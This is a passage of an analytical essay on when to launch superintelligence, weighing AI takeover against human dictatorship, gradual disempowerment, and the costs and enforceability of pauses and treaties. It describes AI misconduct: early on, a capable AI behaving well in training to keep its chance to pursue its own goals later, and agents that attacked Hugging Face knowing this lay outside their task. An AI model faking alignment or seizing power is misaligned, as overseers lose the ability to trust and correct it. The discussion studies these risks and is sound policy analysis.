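Davidson thinks this follows from what humans and AIs have each been rewarded for. Evolution favored people who were selfish when they could get away with it, and people still often benefit from selfishness. Developers reward models for appearing helpful and kind, and can monitor a model in training much more closely than any society monitors its members. A human ruler might be sadistic or vengeful, but developers have no reason to train those traits into an AI. Davidson also expects that an AI able to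 seize power would be too competent to make certain catastrophic mistakes, though he accepts that a human ruler could avoid them by taking an AI's advice.

An AI may appear to have good values in training without having them. In the forum discussion of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover*, one reader argues that a sufficiently capable AI would behave well in training whatever its goals, because good behaviour earns the reward and preserves its chance to pursue those goals later. Developers would then learn very little from training about what the AI would do with power. Another reader notes that models lose nothing by being generous in a test, since they have no money to give up.

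Davidson himself raises a further problem, which is that developers increasingly train models on tasks such as programming, where software scores the result automatically. This training rewards drives such as making steady progress and avoiding anything the task doesn't strictly require. An AI that ruled with those drives might fill the future with activity that has almost no value to people. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing this kind of score, and they knew that the attack was outside their task. Their behaviour suggests that Davidson's picture of kindly models is out of date, although nobody outside OpenAI knows how the training produced that behaviour.

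### What a takeover would tell us about the ruler

The main reply to Davidson is that the comparison should use the kind of AI that would take over, not the average AI. If an AI has taken over, its developers failed to align it, and its earlier good behaviour may have been part of that failure.

For example, suppose 90% of the superintelligences that developers might build would have good values and 10% would have bad ones. Suppose also that half of those with bad values would seize power, but only 1% of those with good values would. Systems with bad values would then carry out about 85% of AI takeovers, despite being only 10% of the systems that might be built.

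The same reasoning applies to people. If one in ten leaders able to seize the world were cruel, and cruel and decent leaders acted on the chance at the rates used above, 85% of human takeovers would put a cruel person in charge. Davidson expects this selection to be strong, because people vary enormously in how moral they are and those who grab absolute power tend to be self-obsessed and ruthless. So it isn't useful to compare a superintelligence that has gone wrong with one seized by an ordinary decent person.

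Davidson offers a partial defense of the AI. Whether it seizes power may depend less on its ultimate values than on whether it accepts correction and respects the law. Developers could fail to make it accept correction but still make it care about people. If 20% of AIs with good values would seize power, instead of 1%, systems with bad values would carry out only about 22% of AI takeovers.

But the two failures probably go together. Several readers in the forum discussion distinguish worlds where alignment is easy from worlds where it is hard. If it is easy, an AI that took over might well be kind, but a takeover is also unlikely. A takeover would therefore suggest that alignment is hard and that the attempt to give the AI good values also failed. This seems the strongest point against Davidson, and it applies especially to an early launch by a developer with no alignment plan.

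People also seem more likely to survive a takeover by a human than one by an AI. Almost nobody wants humanity to die out, and even a tyrant usually wants other people to love or fear him. One participant doubts that this would protect anyone. Past conquerors needed followers, but a ruler with superintelligence could replace people with AI companions that were funnier, more attractive and more obedient. That is possible, but an AI with no interest in people would have even less reason to keep them alive.

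AI rule need not mean extinction either. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* compares humanity to an imaginary civilisation of octopuses. Humans probably wouldn't let the octopuses die out if saving them were safe and took almost no resources, and AIs that had absorbed a little human concern might treat us the same way. We would survive but never again decide anything important. This might be better than life under a sadistic human ruler and worse than life under a lazy one, so neither AI takeover nor human takeover is worse in every case.

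### Losing influence without a takeover

People could lose power without anyone seizing it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies and governments serve people largely because they depend on them. Workers receive about 60% of American national income, and consumers account for about 70% of spending. A café sells coffee to ordinary people because they have money, and most of them have money because somebody needs their work. If AI did that work more cheaply, much of the money would stop going to them.

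Governments depend on people in a similar way. They need taxpayers, so they have a reason to educate workers and keep them healthy. Even totalitarian states need soldiers and police officers, who can refuse to fire on a crowd. AI could remove each of these dependencies even if every AI system did exactly what its owner asked. A company or country that insisted on keeping people in charge might lose to a competitor that didn't, and the winners could use their wealth to influence the laws that might otherwise restrain them.

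Kulveit and colleagues describe a mild and a severe form of the result. In the mild form, people are rich, perhaps through government payments, and still vote, but AI systems draft the laws and almost nobody can understand or change what the state does. In the severe form, AI businesses outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford to live.

The closest existing evidence comes from states that live on oil revenue instead of taxes. Kulveit and colleagues note that such states tend to depend less on their citizens and be less attentive to them. Saudi Arabia fits this pattern, but Norway doesn't. Norway was a democracy before it found oil in 1969, and it ranks third in the world in the *Democracy Report 2026* (Nord, Altman and colleagues, 2026), while Saudi Arabia is in the bottom tenth. Good institutions can therefore survive large revenues that don't come from taxpayers. But Norway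 still needs its people as workers, officials and soldiers, so we can't infer from it what would happen to a state that didn't need its people at all.

This danger affects the choice of when to launch because it could arise without superintelligence. If companies stopped short of superintelligence but kept replacing workers, officials and soldiers with weaker AI, people could lose most of their bargaining power during the wait. They would then be less able to demand a share of control at launch. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, Will MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that some agreements to share power are feasible only if people work on them before AI progress speeds up. One likely reason is that rivals have more to gain from a promise to share when they don't yet know which of them will win.

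### Rulers now and rulers later

An early launch would probably happen in the United States, under the companies and officials now in charge. Some people would prefer to wait for better ones. Others fear that autocracies are gaining ground and want democracies to get superintelligence while they still lead.

Recent trends support pessimism about human institutions. Nord and colleagues report that 74% of the world's people lived in autocracies in 2025, up from 50% in 2005. Their main democracy index runs from 0 to 1 and draws on the judgements of thousands of scholars and country experts. The United States' score fell by 24% in a single year, and its rank fell from 20th to 51st.

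But the same figures show that such trends are a poor guide to the future. In 2005, 27 countries were becoming more democratic and 12 less so. Anyone who extended that trend would have expected a freer world by now, but in 2025 only 18 countries were becoming more democratic and 44 less so. Extending the present trend could be just as wrong, since Poland and Brazil have both recently reversed a decline after an election. A commentary in the same volume warns that people often read too much into current trends.

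The world average may not matter much, because only a few governments and companies are likely to launch a superintelligence. A single election or new chief executive could change who controls it. Recommending a 30-year wait because rulers will be wiser by then, or a launch next year because they will be worse, requires a forecast that nobody in 1995 could have made about 2025.

A specific reform is better evidence for waiting than a general forecast about institutions. If a legislature is about to require that military AI obey the law and not a particular leader, waiting two years has a definite benefit. Waiting would also help if it gave inspectors time to become able to detect secret loyalties in AI systems.

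Launching first wouldn't necessarily keep democracies ahead, either. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect advanced AI to make very rapid industrial growth possible. Authoritarian countries might then grow faster than democracies, because they can save and reinvest more of their output and are more willing to ignore environmental rules. An early launch could then start the shift of power that its supporters wanted to prevent.

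### American and Chinese control

The obvious difference between the two leading contenders, the United States and China, is how much each limits its ruler. The United States scored 0.57 on the democracy index in 2025, and China was in the bottom tenth of countries. An American president who tried to use a superintelligence to stay in power would face courts, rival parties and an election, while China's leader would face far fewer obstacles. But the American limits are weakening. Nord and colleagues' measure of the legislature's power to restrain the president fell from 0.86 to 0.61 in a year. The measure for the courts fell only from 0.90 to 0.84, and the scores for elections held steady.

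China's ruling party tightly controls the country's companies, so a company seems less likely to take over there than in the United States, but the party already has the kind of power that a superintelligence could make permanent. American companies have more freedom from the state, which makes it harder for a president to capture them but easier for an executive to gain dangerous power.

Nearly four in five people live outside the United States and China, and neither government answers to them. They have reasons to fear both, since China has detained Uyghurs on a massive scale in Xinjiang and the United States invaded Iraq over weapons that did not exist. American control still looks somewhat safer, mainly because voters have a better chance of removing a bad ruler before his control becomes complete. That advantage could shrink or grow considerably within one presidential term.

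A modest preference for one country controlling the AI over another is a weak reason to race. Suppose that at a careful pace the United States has a 60% chance of launching first, China has a 40% chance, and the winner has a 20% chance of losing control of the AI. Suppose racing would raise the American chance to 80%, but would also raise the risk of losing control to 40%.

| Who ends up in control | Careful pace | Race |
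|---|---|---|
| The United States | 48% | 48% |
| China | 32% | 12% |
| The AI | 20% | 40% |

With these invented numbers, the race doesn't change the chance of American control. It replaces 20 percentage points of Chinese control with 20 points of AI control, so an American should want it only if a superintelligence that obeys Beijing would be worse than one that obeys nobody. A Chinese official could make the same calculation with the countries reversed.

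The table leaves out war. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung point out that governments can count missiles but can't easily measure a rival's AI. Each side could believe that it would win a war, or fear that the other would soon be able to destroy its nuclear forces. The political scientist James Fearon doubts that even a superintelligence could overcome the available countermeasures. But a government that feared such an attack might strike first in a crisis even if Fearon is right.

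### Putting a value on dictatorship

How much this should change the launch date depends on how bad a permanent dictatorship would be. Hadshar gives reasons for very different answers. The Khmer Rouge murdered a quarter of Cambodians between 1975 and 1979, and a ruler with superintelligence would have even less to restrain him. But rulers carry out much of their repression to stay in power, so a completely secure ruler would need less of it. He might let people live in greater comfort than today's billionaires. A single world power would also end the race between developers and the danger of war between great powers. Hadshar doesn't find the hopeful arguments very convincing, but thinks they deserve some weight.

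The answer also depends on whose interests count. On the person-affecting view, a dictator who cured ageing and left people alone might make most of those alive today much better off. The impersonal view also counts future people, all of whom could be governed by one person's prejudices, so the loss could be close to that of extinction, or worse if the ruler enjoyed cruelty.

The next table gives a future with shared power a value of 100 and counts extinction or AI rule as 0. It uses the main example, with a 20% launch risk, safety progress of 10% a year and a background hazard of 0.1%. An aligned launch today has a 20% chance of ending in a dictatorship. Over the next 30 years, that chance either falls steadily to 10% or rises steadily to 40%, and then stays there.

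| Value of a dictatorship | Share of dictatorships | Launch now | Wait 10 years | Wait 30 years | Best wait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, close to ordinary life | Falls to 10% | 78 | 90 | 95 | 30 years |
| 10, close to extinction | Falls to 10% | 66 | 78 | 87 | 30 years |
| 90, close to ordinary life | Rises to 40% | 78 | 89 | 92 | 25 years |
| 10, close to extinction | Rises to 40% | 66 | 70 | 61 | 9 years |

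Someone who thinks a dictatorship would be tolerable should wait 25 or 30 years whether politics is improving or getting worse, because avoiding a misaligned launch matters much more than who rules. Someone who thinks a dictatorship would be nearly as bad as extinction should wait 30 years if politics is improving but only nine if it is getting worse. If the share of dictatorships stayed at 20%, the best wait would be 30 years however bad a dictatorship was, because a worse dictatorship would reduce the value of every launch date by the same proportion. Fear of dictatorship is therefore a reason to launch sooner only for someone who also expects dictators to become more likely, and such forecasts have a poor record.

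Davidson's argument would shorten the wait further. If AI rule were worth 50 instead of 0, the best wait in the last row would fall from nine years to about one, because a failed launch would no longer be much worse than the likely alternatives. But the 50 would have to be the value of rule by an AI that had just taken power against its makers' wishes, and the good behavior of today's models is very weak evidence about how such an AI would treat people.

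## Working out what a real delay would achieve and cost

Knowing that the best wait is nine years or 30 is useful only to someone who can choose the launch date. Nobody can, because several companies and governments influence it and they want different things. Bostrom discusses this under the heading "theory of second best", an economists' term for the problem that a step towards an unreachable ideal can make things worse. He warns that the only ways to reach the ideal date may risk producing a much worse one.

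Whether a delay is worth attempting depends partly on what happens if the attempt fails. Suppose people in the main example try to delay the launch by ten years. If they manage it, humanity's chance of success rises from 80% to 92%. If they fail, the careful developers have stopped work and a careless one launches immediately at a 30% risk, so the chance falls to 70%. The attempt is worthwhile only if it has at least a 46% chance of working. If failure would leave the original launch in place, any chance of working would be enough.

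Governments also move the date without meaning to. Bostrom's examples include limits on chip exports, taxes on data centres and laws that make it harder to replace workers.

### Who can impose a pause

Bostrom distinguishes three kinds of pause, by who imposes them.

| | A leading company spends its lead | A government orders a halt | Countries agree on a prohibition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who enforces it | The company | The state, by law | The member countries, by inspecting one another |
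| How long it can last | Until a competitor catches up, usually months | Until the government lifts it or fears a foreign rival | Years or decades |
| How it is likely to fail | Competitors carry on | Military projects get an exemption, or the halt drags on | A member cheats, or the halt never ends |

Bostrom finds a voluntary pause by a leading company relatively attractive because it needs no new authority and ends by itself. A competitor that catches up might also agree to pause if the case for caution is strong enough. But the pause can't last longer than the company's lead, which is very short when competition is close.

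A leading country may be able to pause for longer than the length of its lead. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, adopts the AI Futures Project's judgement that a country six months behind would need about a year to catch a leader that stopped. This is possible if the follower progresses mostly by copying, because it would slow down as it had less left to copy. In Gan's model, copying supplies 81% of the follower's progress at first. In the same model, a leader that spent the whole year on safety research would cut the chance of catastrophe from 80% to 29% but lose its lead.

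A government can stop every company in its territory, so no domestic competitor gains from the halt. Bostrom thinks it might be better in theory to allow a launch once a developer meets a safety standard, but that the standard would be hard to write down precisely. He also thinks the politics behind a halt affect how long it lasts, because officials who impose one for practical reasons can lift it more easily than a government that came to power because of hostility to AI.

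An international agreement could be temporary. If American and Chinese projects were level, neither could slow down alone without falling behind, but both might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period. Inspectors could check that their biggest data centres were idle.

### What one company's delay buys

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei called on companies to improve AI more slowly so that work on its risks could keep up. He is also aware of the harm that delay does. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later.

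His second essay, on 30 November, announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model by six weeks. WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he called this "substantial", because American companies are usually only a few months apart and seldom lead Chinese developers by more than six to 12 months. He said Anthropic would extend the delay if its safety work had not progressed enough by January.

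The AI Futures Project replied the next day in Lifland's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026). Its forecasters estimate that the delay will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. This is compatible with Amodei's view. Six weeks can be a large part of one company's lead and still barely affect when the first dangerous system appears, because Anthropic's competitors have not stopped and its own smaller-scale research continues.

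In the main example, a year of safety research takes about two percentage points off a 20% launch risk. Six weeks would take off about 0.2 points, and two or three days about 0.01. Anthropic's delay could be worth more than this if its researchers make unusually fast progress in those weeks, or if other companies follow.

Outsiders also have trouble checking the delay. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on a software developer's blog, notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. The company had already told investors in October that it had put off training a new model "for more than a month". The post accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, since a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk.

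Anthropic also promised not to use any new frontier model for capabilities research for 14 days after training it. Häggström, in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), calls this hopelessly inadequate. He imagines six more generations of Claude after AI begins to improve itself rapidly, in which case the waits would total 84 days. The rule also exempts safety research, and Anthropic decides which research counts as safety. Much of the work of understanding a model can help with both safety and capabilities.

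### Slowing down together

Companies would lose less of their competitive position if they all slowed down at once. Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* describes the three stages of Amodei's September plan. Independent evaluators would first work inside AI companies, then companies in democratic countries would coordinate, and eventually there would be some coordination with China. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind expressed support, but Trump and Beijing rejected the idea.

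In a letter reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, 1,224 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for pacing automated AI research. They weren't asking anybody to slow down yet. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, argue for preparing in this way while the danger is uncertain, as long as the preparations would do little harm if the danger proved exaggerated.

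Companies that agree to slow down need a common measure of how capable their models are. On the day Amodei's November essay was published, OpenAI's leaders proposed that AI companies agree on a series of limits on how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They suggested using perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text, so a lower score means a better model.

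Jared Kaplan of Anthropic replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published his company's scores and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. He also expected such a limit to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for good results. This training can make a model much better at hacking, for example, without making it better at predicting text. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were pursuing a score, so a limit that encouraged more training for scores could make AI less safe.

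Competition law is another obstacle. On 18 September, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, alleging that their leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement between competitors. The Associated Press reported that Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work did not have to wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts who answered a question from the US Chamber of Commerce opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

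Altman's position seems reasonable for sharing safety tests, which takes nothing away from customers. An agreement to release models later is riskier, because it limits what customers can buy. Guidance may therefore be enough for joint research but not for a joint delay. A law requiring every company to wait would largely avoid that risk, since the companies would be obeying the government instead of making a deal with one another.

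### How a pause can backfire

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could do harm. Many involve work moving elsewhere. If careful companies stop, less scrupulous developers or less cooperative countries may continue, perhaps in secret. An exemption for national security would move work from civilian companies to the armed forces. Bostrom expects that shift to reduce openness, increase interest in destructive uses, raise the risk that someone uses AI to seize power, and perhaps make safety research less competent.

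In Gan's model of two countries, a sensible domestic rule can have this effect. One such rule slows the leader whenever the monthly risk from its AI reaches a ceiling. The risk from the leader's own AI falls from 75% to 65%, but the world's total risk rises from 80% to 97% if the follower keeps racing. The ceiling slows the leader mainly near the end, when AI is most dangerous. This gives the follower time to catch up, and the world has two very dangerous programmes for longer.

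A pause can also create a hardware overhang, in which unused computing power makes later progress abrupt. Society would then get no practice with intermediate systems. Bostrom suggests that in an extreme case, the pause could last until superintelligence can run on ordinary consumer hardware, and nobody could then control who builds it.

This danger depends on when the pause happens. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan considers a 12-month pause in which researchers learn nothing and computing power keeps growing. A pause at the start of the 18 months of development leading to superhuman AI lowers the chance of catastrophe by almost five percentage points. The model is still fairly safe at that stage, and the extra computing power later helps developers get through the dangerous levels more quickly. A pause that starts after about month 13 raises the risk. The benefit of an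 early pause depends on the assumption that advancing twice as fast is only twice as dangerous per month. If it is more than twice as dangerous, the faster progress after an early pause could make the pause do more harm than good.

Enforcing a delay could strengthen the state, because a government able to find every forbidden AI project would also be better able to find its opponents. This danger is much smaller if inspectors only need to visit a few hundred large data centres than if they have to watch what people do on their own computers. Enforcement would therefore become more intrusive, as well as more difficult, if AI became cheap enough to develop on personal computers.

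A temporary halt could also become permanent. Bostrom compares this to a swimmer who means to get into cold water but always prefers to wait another minute. Officials could postpone the launch each time the date arrived. Even if every official stuck to their plans, the people in charge might always be neither very old nor very ill, and so be willing to wait because they had decades left. Competition would probably end such a delay, so an indefinite halt is most likely under a single dominant power or a world body with wide discretion.

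An endless halt would be very bad for people who are dying now. It would lower humanity's chance of survival slowly, since a hazard of 0.1% a year takes about 70 years to cause a 7% loss. A later generation could also end the halt, whereas nobody could undo a failed launch. On the impersonal view, halting for too long is therefore a less dangerous mistake than launching too soon, unless the body enforcing the halt becomes a lasting tyranny.

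Campaigning for a pause can do harm even if it fails. If campaigners predict disaster and none occurs, people may ignore later warnings. If they win a halt too early, people may decide it was pointless and refuse another when it would help more. A campaign could also encourage governments to race by convincing them that AI is strategically vital. But Bostrom notes that a failed campaign might win more money for safety research as a compromise.

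### The case for a treaty

Supporters of a treaty can accept that most of these dangers are real and reply that many come from pausing while others continue. If every country capable of building superintelligence stops, no careless rival is left to take the lead. Zvi notes in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that Amodei's objection about authoritarian states seems to concern a halt that China doesn't join. He wants Amodei to say whether a pause would be desirable if everyone took part.

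Lifland thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary, because making the risk very small would take many years of slower development and the American lead is much shorter than that. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race regardless, he would resume research but proceed as slowly as possible without losing to China.

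The order is risky because the United States would be losing its lead while it negotiated. If a rival needs a year to catch up, the talks have about a year to succeed. The talks that produced the first US-Soviet limits on strategic arms lasted two and a half years. But negotiators could shorten the task by first agreeing on a brief joint suspension and then settling the details during it.

Andrea Miotti, the founder of the campaign group ControlAI, argues in Persuasion that countries could enforce a prohibition because building advanced AI takes an enormous industrial process. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips. One Dutch company, ASML, builds the machines needed to make them, and Nvidia designs most of the leading chips. Large data centres use as much power as small cities, and satellites can see them. Treaty members could respond to a violation with export controls,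 sanctions or shared intelligence.

Miotti also warns that this opportunity may close within a few years, as better algorithms and chips reduce the resources needed. This makes an early agreement more attractive, but a treaty based on counting data centres could become unenforceable while still in force. Negotiators would have to limit progress in chips and algorithms too, or use the time to find another way to check compliance.

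His comparison with nuclear weapons is only partly encouraging. He is right that no country has used one in war since 1945, but nine countries now have them. A treaty that left nine countries with a superintelligence none of them could control would have failed. Still, rivals have managed to inspect one another and slow the spread of nuclear weapons, which might be enough for a treaty meant to delay superintelligence.

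The AI Futures Project's proposal, Plan A, has that more limited aim. The United States and China would agree in 2029 to avoid a race, pause in 2035 when AI reaches the level of top human experts, and resume in 2040. Semafor's *View* describes the plan as a bit like a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics and greed. It also argues that existing AI could support years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today. If so, stopping before superintelligence would give up much less of AI's benefit than ending all use of AI.

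### When extra time lowers the risk

The benefit of a pause depends on what safety researchers achieve during it. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* examines two promises a regulator might make. One is that the combined risk of catastrophe from all developers will never exceed about 5% a month. The other is that no stage of AI development will arrive more than 12 months late, so that a foreign rival can't take the lead.

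In Gan's example, the last model in the 18-month climb would be about 57 times too dangerous to meet the risk limit if researchers had learned nothing. They therefore have to halve the danger nearly six times. If all computing power went into safety research, each halving would take 2.9 months. The total is

ln(57) / 0.236 ≈ 17 months

where 0.236 is the monthly rate at which research lowers the danger. The regulator has 30 months available, made up of the usual 18 and the 12 months of permitted delay. But if research is less than 57% as productive as Gan assumes, even 30 months is too short and no rule can keep both promises.

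Gan then describes a plan that works if research is at least 69% as productive as assumed. The developer uses all its computing power for safety research for a year, then follows the original development path a year late. Computing power quadruples in that year, so the developer needs only an eighth of it for development instead of half, and can use the rest for safety. At 69% productivity, this leaves an 8% chance of catastrophe, compared with 75% at full speed in the original example. Customers get no service for 30 months and lose about 13% of the value they would have received over five years.

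If research is as productive as Gan assumes, a plan that takes less value from customers is enough. The developer spends seven and a half months on safety alone, then divides its computing power among development, safety and customers. Customers lose 4% of the five-year value, and the chance of catastrophe is again about 8%. Good evidence that safety research works would therefore reduce how much value customers lose to caution.

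If research achieves nothing, slowing down can be harmful. A rule that cut the share of computing power used for development from 50% to about 8% would raise the chance of catastrophe by five percentage points, because people would spend longer living with dangerous models. Making developers do their research with older models would raise it by 17 points, because most of the delay would come near the end.

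Gan derives the speed of safety research from the AI Futures Project's judgement that a strict safety regime would cut the risk from 75% to 40%. This implies that a year of ordinary safety research removes about 64% of later danger, compared with about 10% in the main example. At the 10% rate, making the final model 57 times safer would take around 40 years.

Much of the disagreement between supporters of a short pause and supporters of a decades-long treaty is therefore about how fast safety research can progress. If it progresses rapidly once a system exists, a year might be enough. If it takes decades, a company's lead is far too short, and making superintelligence safe would require an agreement between rivals.

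### How long rivals could hold back

*Agreements Have a Clock* examines how long such an agreement could last. In its scenario, a leading country and a follower six months behind both stop improving AI but continue safety research. If they resume development after two years, the chance of catastrophe is 7%, compared with 80% if they race. These figures assume that the first country to reach superintelligence can make the other's AI safe as well. If each country has to get there safely on its own, the chance is 79% after the two-year pause and 99% in a race, so an agreement that ends with both countries resuming their own programmes may achieve much less.

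Each government is also tempted to cheat. Gan gives a country 2.5 points if both keep the agreement and 1 if both race. A country that secretly develops AI and gets away with it receives 3.2, while the country left waiting receives 0.6. If inspectors discover the secret programme in time, the other country resumes development and both receive 1. Cheating stops being worthwhile when the chance of discovery in time is at least *p*, where

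3.2(1 − p) + 1p = 2.5

This gives a *p* of about 32%. At the start of the pause, a cheating follower would need 12 months to catch up, so inspectors have that long to detect it. After a year they have only 8.6 months, and after two years 5.7, because computing power keeps growing and a secret programme could advance faster. The gap between the two countries' known AI systems hasn't changed, but inspectors have to work harder each year to keep the same chance of catching a cheat. Eventually this burden outweighs what the countries gain from the agreement.

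| Change to the example | Last month in which both countries still gain from the agreement |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both do the same safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never worthwhile |
| Computing power doubles every three months instead of six | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much computing power as the leader | Never worthwhile |

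None of these agreements lasts as long as Plan A's five-year pause, but the countries in the model never limit their computing power. If they also stopped adding chips, growth in computing power would no longer shorten the time needed to catch up, although better algorithms still could. Plan A could reasonably add a cap on chips, since its inspectors already count them.

The exact months are not forecasts, because Gan chose the points and the cost of monitoring for illustration. A 32% chance of discovery also gives a country that cheats a 68% chance of success, and many governments would want better protection than that. To have a 90% chance of catching a cheat in time at the start, inspectors would need about six times as much monitoring, which is more than either country in the example would pay for.

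Very high stakes can undermine the agreement. If racing carries an 80% risk of catastrophe, a government that discovers cheating may prefer to stay paused, and its rival knows this. In that version, the threat to resume racing becomes believable only after six months of safety research have made a race less deadly, and the agreement then works only until about month ten. Governments that fear AI would therefore need an agreement with a penalty less dangerous than rejoining the race, such as sanctions or cutting off chip supplies.

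### Questions to ask about a proposed delay

1. **What stops?** A delay in training one model is much smaller than a halt to frontier research. Anthropic postponed the main training of its next model, but continued selling existing models and doing smaller-scale research. A proposal should also say whether companies may keep adding chips and improving algorithms, because these determine how fast AI advances afterwards.

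2. **Who could continue?** After Anthropic's delay, every other developer could. Under Plan A, the main worries would be secret programmes and countries outside the agreement. The time these would need to catch up limits how long the pause can safely last, and inspectors have to discover a violation well within that time.

3. **What safety work fills the time?** People need to know who will do it, how much computing power they will have, and whether it will help with later models. If it would make a launch only slightly safer each year, a delay of weeks can't achieve much. If nobody does any useful work, the delay may increase the total risk.

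4. **What evidence ends it?** Anthropic will decide for itself whether its safety work is good enough to resume. Plan A has a restart date, but researchers may not have solved the problem by 2040. A better proposal would name the tests that a system must pass and an independent body to judge them. It would also set a date for reviewing the pause, so that officials have to justify continuing it.
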